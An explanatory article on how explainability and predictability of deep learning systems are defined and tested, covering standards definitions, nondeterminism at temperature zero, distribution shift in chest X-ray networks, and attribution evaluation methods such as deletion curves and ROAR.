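# How explainability and predictability of deep learning systems are defined and measured

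## What makes a deep network hard to understand and hard to foresee?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many successive stages of arithmetic. Engineers choose the general form of the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers inside it by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. These networks classify medical images, transcribe speech, and write text and software. Researchers who study explainability want to know why a network gave a particular output, while those who study predictability want to know how well anyone can tell in advance what a network will do.

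### Layers, parameters and opacity

Each stage of the arithmetic is a layer, and a deep network has many layers. In the simplest design, a layer takes a list of numbers x and computes f(Wx + b). It multiplies the list by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple fixed function f to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The output becomes the input of the next layer. The numbers in every layer's W and b are the network's parameters. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each possible answer.

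During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the known answer, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this with more examples. Nobody chooses the value of any individual parameter or writes down what it is for.

Deep networks are hard to understand partly because they are so large. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters in about 100 layers and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 300 years to follow a single classification, and today's language models are far larger.

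The owner of a network can print every parameter and log every operation. Gilpin and colleagues count such a record as a perfectly complete explanation, but a person can't use it. A single weight does not stand for "fluid in the left lung" or anything else a doctor would recognise, and its effect on the output depends on the values of many other weights. By contrast, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, regard the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. Programmers wrote that code in named functions with purposes they could state, so someone looking for a fault can follow the names. A network's parameters have no such names. Some companies also keep their parameters secret, but publishing them would not make them easier to understand.

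### An invented X-ray network

Suppose a network flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers test it on 100 X-rays that they left out of training and for which doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis. The network is right about 90 of them.

A hospital considering the program can use the figure of 90 in 100 to estimate roughly how often it will fail on X-rays like those in the test. But the figure doesn't explain any single answer or show which ten are wrong before a doctor has checked them. It also counts missed pneumonias, which may go untreated, the same as false alarms, which may lead only to a second look. If only 10 of the 100 patients had pneumonia, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would also have been right 90 times.

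| The hospital's question | Property | Meaning in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network give this answer? | Explainability | The degree to which a given audience can come to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour |
| Will the next answer be right? | Predictability | The degree to which a stated predictor can foresee a stated aspect of a system's behaviour |
| How often does it fail? | Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results under stated conditions |
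| What harm do its failures do? | Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable |

Researchers dispute what explainability and predictability mean. The meanings of reliability and safety are more settled, because engineers had standard definitions for them before deep learning. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page from a working group on international AI standards, collects the official definitions, and the two lower rows of the table follow them closely. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) treats reliability, explainability and predictability as separate properties, with a clause for each.

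The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A network that fails rarely but disastrously can therefore be less safe than one that fails often but harmlessly.

### Why ordinary software checks fall short

To test a conventional program, engineers start with a specification, a statement of what the program must do. They derive test cases from it, run the program and compare the results with its requirements. A test oracle is whatever they use to decide whether a test has passed. Every part of this process is difficult with a deep network.

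Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what pneumonia looks like, so developers supply labelled examples, which have to serve as the specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes machine learning as driven less by specification than by observation of data, and lists the lack of a prior specification among the obstacles to verification. A gap in the examples is therefore a gap in the specification, and it may go unnoticed. Even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

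A deep network also has too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is small for an X-ray, has more than 10^120,000 possible versions if each pixel can take 256 shades. Ordinary software can't be tested on every input either, but a tester can read the code, find ranges of input that it handles the same way, and try a few cases from each. Nobody knows where such ranges begin and end in a network. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. In another, researchers built images that looked like white noise but that networks classified as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. A network that classifies one X-ray correctly may therefore misclassify a nearly identical one.

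Testing a system also requires an oracle, a source of correct answers to check its outputs against. For X-rays, the oracle consists of doctors' diagnoses, which take time and money to collect. The Bureau of Indian Standards considers it infeasible to prepare an oracle large enough to test all outcomes during development. Developers can instead compare the system's answers with those of an independently built system, but if both systems learned from the same data, they are likely to share the gaps in that data, and the comparison will tend to miss them.

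Engineers can use existing safety standards to review the software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic. But according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, it is more likely than not that existing standards only partly cover the deep learning model that runs on those libraries, or that no known method can show the model's risk is low enough.

### Surprise without chance

Even a well-tested network can surprise its users, because the computation may be too complex to follow, the program may draw its output at random, or the conditions of use may have changed. It is useful to distinguish these causes because they need different remedies.

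Once trained, the X-ray network is in principle a fixed mathematical function, so the same image gets the same score every time. Any surprise arises because people have no shorter way to find the output than running the computation. In the experiments with altered images and white noise, for example, nothing random happened, but the outputs still astonished the experimenters.

A deterministic network is perfectly predictable in the sense that anyone with a copy can run it on an image and learn exactly what the original will output. This helps the hospital very little, because the copy doesn't show whether the answer is right, and nobody can run it on X-rays that do not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues call some unexpected failures inevitable, arguing that the real world is much more complex than even a large test set, though this is a judgement in a survey and not a measured rate.

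### Chance, and variation at temperature zero

A language model adds chance on purpose. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The number T is the temperature. With only two candidate tokens whose scores differ by one, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Someone who knows these probabilities cannot foresee the result of a single draw, but can foresee quite well how often each token will come up in a thousand draws.

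Developers want this variety, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits with gains in fluency, creativity and even correctness on reasoning tasks. The paper distinguishes this intentional randomness from unintended randomness from the computing system. At temperature zero, the intentional randomness disappears because the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The output should then be the same on every run, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

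In practice, a model's output often varies even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which a large model was given the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the next one, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

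Rounding can make a language model answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The errors inside a language model are usually tiny, but they can change which token it chooses when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run on the same question. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the rest of the two texts can differ too.

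Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed only in the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic) and the number of requests processed together. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with zero for 32-bit numbers. The 9 points are a worst case because the set has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger set of problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

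Researchers disagree about why the order of the sums changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how the GPU schedules parallel computations. Thinking Machines argues that the cause is the server's load, since a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results each time. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. When Thinking Machines' researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though the system ran slower. This is strong evidence for their explanation of what happens on a single server.

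Different hardware adds further variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested the remedy proposed by Yuan's group on three types of GPU. The three did not all give identical results in any of seven test multiplications. When the order of every sum was fixed in advance, the results were identical in all seven. The researchers also found that one model's standard prompt contained the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight used different inputs. This caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to give diverging outputs that looked like a hardware effect.

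Variation at temperature zero comes mostly from things the user cannot see, such as other people's requests, rather than from chance in the strict sense. Engineers can remove much of it, though this slows the system somewhat. Removing it makes the system repeatable but not necessarily correct, since a network can give the same wrong diagnosis a thousand times.

### Changed conditions of use

The developers of the X-ray network took their 100 test cases from particular hospitals, machines and patients, and images from elsewhere may differ. A difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it is called a distribution shift. It can lower the share of right answers even when the network's parameters don't change.

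*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case close to the invented example. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and scored its networks by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two but 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana.

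Much of the higher score seems to have come from a shortcut. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test. A network built to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of equal size and equal overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference in rates raised the score on the familiar hospitals but brought no such gain in Indiana. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885), and the researchers could not rule out other differences between the sites.

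Some networks for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays have taken similar shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that these networks were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training but performed poorly on X-rays from new sources. They traced the gap to features such as differences between X-ray machines.

However, new conditions do not always worsen a network's performance. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on inpatients at one Boston hospital and tested it on outpatients of the Veterans Healthcare Administration, over 93% of whom were men. AUC fell by a statistically significant amount for only two of 14 findings. For pneumonia, it fell from 0.713 to 0.683, which could easily be due to chance.

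Proof that the data have changed is also not proof of harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray networks only in directions that the last layer cancels out, so the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. A hospital whose monitor reports unfamiliar X-rays therefore still needs doctors to check a sample of the diagnoses to find out whether the network has got worse.

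## What does it mean to say that a network is explainable?

Researchers have never agreed on what "explainable" means. A hospital that asks for an explainable X-ray network might receive a coloured picture, a paragraph of text, a short list of rules or a printout of every parameter, and the supplier could defend any of these as meeting the request. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 terms that the field often uses interchangeably, including transparency, intelligibility, justification and cause. They also criticise circular definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

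### The official definitions

The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to "express important factors influencing" its results in a way that people can understand. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix* repeats this definition and adds that the aim is to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system's course of action was the best one. A system can therefore meet the definition even when the diagnosis it explains is wrong. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on software testing instead defined explainability as how well people understand how a system reached a result.

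The March 2025 draft of the technical specification TS 6254 defines explainability in terms of both the system and its audience, as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC published the final specification that September.

Under the 2022 standard, a developer has to show that the system outputs the important factors and that these factors did influence the result. Under the draft, the developer must first name an audience, since a radiologist may understand an explanation that a patient does not. The system does not have to produce an explanation in words or pictures. The draft also allows for interpretations that people reach by studying a system directly, so a decision chart small enough to read could qualify on its own.

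### Rationale, justification and faithfulness

The draft distinguishes two kinds of reason for a system's decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it played a part in the system's process.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had picked up on the word "portable" in some X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything medical. Suppose the invented network does the same, and is given an X-ray with that word in one corner and a cloudy patch in the left lung. If the word raised the score, the word is the rationale. The cloudy patch may be a good justification for the same answer, since a doctor could diagnose pneumonia from it, but it isn't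 why the network gave that answer.

This distinction roughly matches the one between faithfulness, how well an explanation agrees with what the network actually computed, and plausibility, how convincing people find it. An explanation that cites the word "portable" is faithful, though a doctor would find it absurd, while one that cites the cloudy patch is plausible but unfaithful. The match is only rough because plausibility depends on the reader. For example, patients may be unconvinced by a sound justification full of medical terms but accept a fluent sentence that explains nothing.

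Plausible but unfaithful explanations can arise without any intent to deceive. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model chose actions and a separate model learned to reproduce human players' explanations. The second model was trained to sound like a player, not to give the real reasons for the first model's choices. Lipton compares this with university admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

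The draft counts both rationales and justifications as reasons. By its wording, a system that gave good justifications but no true rationales could still be explainable, whereas the 2022 definition covers only factors that influence the results. Which one people need depends on their purpose. An engineer looking for the "portable" fault needs the rationale. Someone who was refused a bank loan may care more about the justification. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that the right to an explanation in European data protection law arguably concerns justification. They add that even a justification takes some account of how the decision came about. Rudin finds it unclear whether the law requires an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful.

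A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason for a prediction. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. "Lower risk because of asthma" would have been a faithful explanation, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

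### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

Lipton divides research on interpretability into two approaches. The first is to use transparent models, whose workings people can see. The second is to add post-hoc explanations, which extract useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

Transparency comes at several levels. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and one form of it is a proof that training will settle on a single solution. A deep X-ray network has none of these properties, although its input pixels do mean something to people.

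Simple kinds of model don't automatically have these properties. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules, or a linear model with many inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the sign of the weight on vaccination may depend on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy. Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to give a specific definition first.

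The best-known post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is the saliency map. It gives each pixel a score

s_i = |∂f(x) / ∂x_i|

where f(x) is the network's score for a class, such as pneumonia, and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. The score measures how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change the output. A program then colours the high-scoring pixels to make a heat map. Other post-hoc methods show the user similar past cases or train a simple model to imitate the network.

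Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations of networks for high-stakes decisions and reserves the word "interpretable" for models whose form developers constrain so that people can understand or use them. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the network perfectly would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the network. An imperfect explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the network in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

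An explanatory model may closely match a system's outputs without being faithful to how the system computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

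As an alternative, Rudin offers a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. The algorithm that found the rules searches for the rule list f that minimises

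(1/n) Σ_i 1[f misclassifies case i] + λ × size(f)

where n is the number of training cases and size(f) is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Developers can therefore count interpretability here, though Rudin insists that the right measure differs from one domain to another.

This is good evidence that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict when the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, such as age and prior offences. It is weaker evidence about X-rays, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. The dilemma is also weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be incomplete but still true. For example, the statement "Covering this corner of the image does not change the score" may be exactly true of a network that nobody fully understands.

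Some philosophers defend post-hoc explanation more broadly. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, accepts that such explanations are often understandable without being faithful to how a network computes its predictions, but argues that giving them is broadly the right approach. *Position* defends post-hoc methods in science and draws a parallel with human experts, who perform reliably and rationalise afterwards, but only on the condition that scientists check their interpretations against empirical results.

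### One answer or all of them, outside or inside

In the draft's terms, a local explanation describes how a model arrived at a single prediction, and a global explanation describes how it arrives at predictions in general. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. The simpler rule h(x) = x is a local explanation that accounts for every output when the input is positive but is wrong for every negative number. The range of a saliency map can be very narrow, since Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

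Explanations also differ in whether they describe the steps between input and output. A saliency map relates pixels to a score but doesn't show what the network does with those pixels. Rudin shows an image for which the maps for a dog and for a musical instrument look essentially the same. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that if a map highlights a shovel, people tend to assume that the network used the concept of a shovel, when it may have used the colour, the shape or some complex combination. Buijsman still holds that such maps correctly represent part of a network's behaviour, a claim that experiments can check.

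Mechanistic interpretability research tries to describe the steps inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and make claims that evidence could refute. They use "explanatory faithfulness" to mean how well such an explanation fits the model.

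The X-ray network could have explanations of all these kinds:

| | One X-ray (local) | X-rays in general (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | A heat map of the pixels that most affect this score | A small decision tree that imitates the network's answers |
| Internal mechanism | A trace of the internal signals that raised this score | An account of how the layers detect cloudy patches and turn them into a score |

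Success in one cell does not guarantee success in the others. The decision tree might give the same answer as the network on nearly every X-ray while using different features. An engineer might know how the layers detect the word "portable" without knowing whether the word affected a particular patient's result.

### Understanding as the test

Sokol and Flach make the audience part of the definition, which they write as an equation:

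Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given", as in probability notation, though nobody can calculate with this formula. It means that someone reaches understanding by reasoning about transparent information from the system, given what the audience already knows. A doctor who knows how to read a decision tree can follow a small one. As the tree grows, every branch remains visible, but the doctor can no longer reason about the whole tree. An algorithm can restore explainability by searching the tree for a similar patient who received a different answer.

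Background knowledge matters even for small models. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical training looked at a picture of a decision tree and wrongly assumed that the feature at the top was the most important.

On this account, developers can establish explainability only by testing people. Sokol and Flach propose questioning the audience, much as teachers examine pupils, to check that people understand an explanation and can do more than recite or copy it. Someone who knows only that flipping a switch lights a bulb can operate the lamp, but someone who knows how current heats the filament can also reason about other circuits. They therefore do not accept simulatability as proof of understanding, since a person may reproduce each step without grasping why it works. An audience can also understand a false explanation, so the information it receives must be true of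 the network. Sokol and Flach warn that post-hoc methods can fail to meet this requirement.

Erasmus and colleagues reach nearly the opposite position by separating explanation from understanding. In the philosophy of science they draw on, an explanation connects premises or causes to the thing it explains, and it need not satisfy anybody. They discuss a network that classifies breast tissue density on mammograms. A person could explain one classification by listing the input values, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, and then deducing the classification from them.

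Erasmus and colleagues argue that a deductive explanation of a network's output would still be an explanation even if it were enormously long, and that the same holds for explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. They conclude that added complexity makes a network's output harder to understand but never less explainable.

In one usage, interpretation means turning one explanation into another that a particular user finds easier to understand. One method is to replace the network f with a simpler function g that keeps the total squared difference, ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx, small. A decision tree can in principle approximate a network arbitrarily closely, but trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, so much of the gain in understanding is lost as the approximation improves.

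This account agrees with Gilpin and colleagues' view that a log of every operation is a complete explanation. It also makes every network explainable, so a hospital would learn nothing from the label. Beisbart and Räz call the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to achieve explainability, which suggests that it is not trivial, and they usually want to understand a model rather than interpret an explanation they already have. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) respond to another critic, Prasetya. Prasetya argues that complexity can prevent explanation on a unificationist account, which holds that to explain is to bring many phenomena under a few common patterns.

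### Whether to define the word at all

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a well-defined problem to solve, because words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Nobody can therefore judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of rules, captures what these words mean. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper under the same title, lists several things that someone might want to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. An account of the inner workings need not supply the reasons. For example, a person who answered a question by describing which of their neurons had fired would give a cause but no justification.

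Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. Treating it as the goal means overlooking other ways to achieve those ends. For instance, a hospital worried that its network misses pneumonia more often in women can compare the error rates for women and men without explaining any of the network's answers.

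Beisbart and Räz call this conclusion "too quick" because understanding may be valuable in itself and interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes. Erasmus and colleagues accept that opacity may have other remedies but deny that this is a reason to stop defining interpretability. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that settling the terms matters in practice because disagreement about their meaning has led to disputes about how to turn them into concrete regulations.

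Lipton observes that people ask for interpretations when they cannot express everything they want from a system as a score. The hospital can compare error rates for women and men because someone thought to do so, but few people would think of comparing X-rays with and without the word "portable" until they noticed that the network used it. Krishnan's advice therefore works best when people already know what might go wrong. Krishnan does not claim that the case for abandoning the concepts is decisive.

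### One heat map, four verdicts

In the earlier example, an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the left lung and the word "portable" in the corner. The network predicts pneumonia, and a heat map highlights the patch. The map is accurate if the patch raised the pneumonia score and misleading if the word did, but the hospital sees the same map either way.

| Definition | What counts as success | If the map is accurate | If the map is misleading |
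|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | The system expresses important factors that influenced the result | Explainable | Not explainable |
| TS 6254 (2025 draft) | A given audience can comprehend a rationale or a justification | Explainable to a radiologist, not to a patient | Explainable to a radiologist, not to a patient |
| Rudin | People can understand the model itself | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |
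| Erasmus and colleagues | An explanation exists, however hard it is to understand | Explainable | Explainable |

The accurate map meets the 2022 standard only if an area of the image counts as a factor. A strict reader could object that the map does not show which properties of the patch mattered.

A radiologist recognises the cloudy patch as grounds for diagnosing pneumonia, while a patient may see only colours. Under the draft, a justification is enough, so the radiologist would still accept the patch as grounds for the diagnosis even if it did not affect the network's answer.

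According to Rudin, no map can make the network interpretable, because the network remains as complicated as before. According to Erasmus and colleagues, the parameters and the input already explain the output, so the network would be explainable without a map. In their view, a map would be a useful interpretation of that explanation, provided it was accurate.

Of these four verdicts, only the one under the 2022 standard depends on whether the map is accurate, which the radiologist cannot tell by looking at the map.

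## How is an explanation tested against what the network computes?

To test whether the patch highlighted on a heat map raised the pneumonia score, someone has to change something, rerun the network, and check whether the output changes as the map implies. Researchers have built several families of such tests for attributions, which are explanations that score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The tests often disagree, largely because "contribution" can mean several things.

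### How to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is the saliency map described earlier, which scores each pixel by how steeply the output changes with that pixel's brightness. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. To find them, a program runs the X-ray through the network, picks the output to explain, and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Training uses the same calculation to find slopes for the parameters.

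A slope covers only tiny changes. If the pneumonia score has levelled off near its maximum, every slope may be close to zero even though the pixels matter a great deal. The method of integrated gradients therefore compares the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of any features. A program blends the baseline into the image in small steps, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies each average by the total change in that pixel:

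φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The resulting scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players. A program starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It does this for every possible order. Each input's score is the average of its changes, and these scores are also complete. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods, usually estimates the averages from samples.

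### Two right answers for max(a, b)

Suppose a network computes max(a, b), the larger of its two inputs. Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Deleting a means setting it to the baseline of 0, which leaves max(0, 1) = 1. Deleting b alone also leaves the output at 1, so a method that deletes one input at a time gives both inputs a score of 0.

The Shapley values average the contributions of a and b over the two orders in which they can switch on. Whichever switches on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets a value of 0.5.

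Both pairs of scores are correct. The zeros are the changes in output when one input alone is removed, and the halves are each input's share of the rise from 0 to 1. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to anyone with too much debt or too short a credit history, and an applicant might have both problems. Fixing either one alone would not change the decision, so single deletion gives each a score of 0. A refusal letter based on those scores would list no reasons, even though either problem is enough for refusal. A letter based on Shapley values would list both problems, but the applicant would still be refused after paying off the debt alone.

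If the network computes min(a, b), the smaller of the two inputs, deleting either one brings the output down to 0, but the Shapley values stay the same:

| Scores for a and b | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the two halves cannot tell whether removing one input would do nothing or wipe out the output.

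Integrated gradients can differ from both methods. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) discusses min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3. The input a is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to these values, so integrated gradients give it the full score of 1, while the Shapley values are again 0.5 each. According to Camburu, the inventors of integrated gradients consider the choice between these answers subjective.

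### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed a test that removes pixels from an image in order of the importance scores the explanation gives them, highest first, and plots the network's output against the fraction removed. If the output depends most on the highest-scored pixels, it drops early and the area under the curve is small.

Suppose the invented X-ray network relies on the word "portable" in one corner, and a program greys out the image a quarter at a time, in the order a map ranks the quarters. One map ranks the quarter with the word first, and the pneumonia score goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the straight lines joining these points is about 0.28. Another map ranks the lungs first and the word last, so the score goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the area is 0.70. A doctor might prefer the second map, but the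 first does better on this test because its area is smaller.

The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. A larger area under the curve indicates a better map. Petsiuk and colleagues designed both tests to avoid comparing maps with outlines people drew around objects. A network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and comparing the map with an outline of the car would penalise it for correctly including the road.

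The results depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the program adds an oval region to a plain background, the sharp edges may lead the network to classify the image as a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion to avoid these edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

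*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also found that sharply focused maps did better on the deletion curve and spread-out maps did better on the insertion curve. Its own method scored best on deletion, while the method of Petsiuk and colleagues did especially well on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better measure because it starts with the real image and stays close to it for the first few steps, whereas insertion starts far from it.

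### Removal followed by retraining

Removing pixels from a photograph may lower the network's output because those pixels were important, or simply because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the fall to 0.5% came mainly from their unfamiliar appearance.

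Their solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trained five networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better method, because it means the removed pixels carried the information the networks needed. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs at several levels of removal, which required 540 modified data sets.

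Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three collections and at every level. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random choice. But two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random choice.

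Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They ranked the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were removed.

A drawback of retraining is that the test no longer examines the original network. If inputs a and b always carry the same information, for example because they are always equal, a network retrained without a can use b instead. ROAR would then show no drop in accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on a. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing at many levels of removal, so that a sudden drop shows when the last copy of the information has been removed.

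Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later raised a more damaging criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they presented at a workshop in 2026. They blurred finished maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to remove other biases.

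The reason seems to be the shape of the holes, since blurred maps tend to remove compact regions. On photographs of birds, the retrained networks were 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle may hide the whole bird. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps raised their scores in a ROAR test to the level of the best methods.

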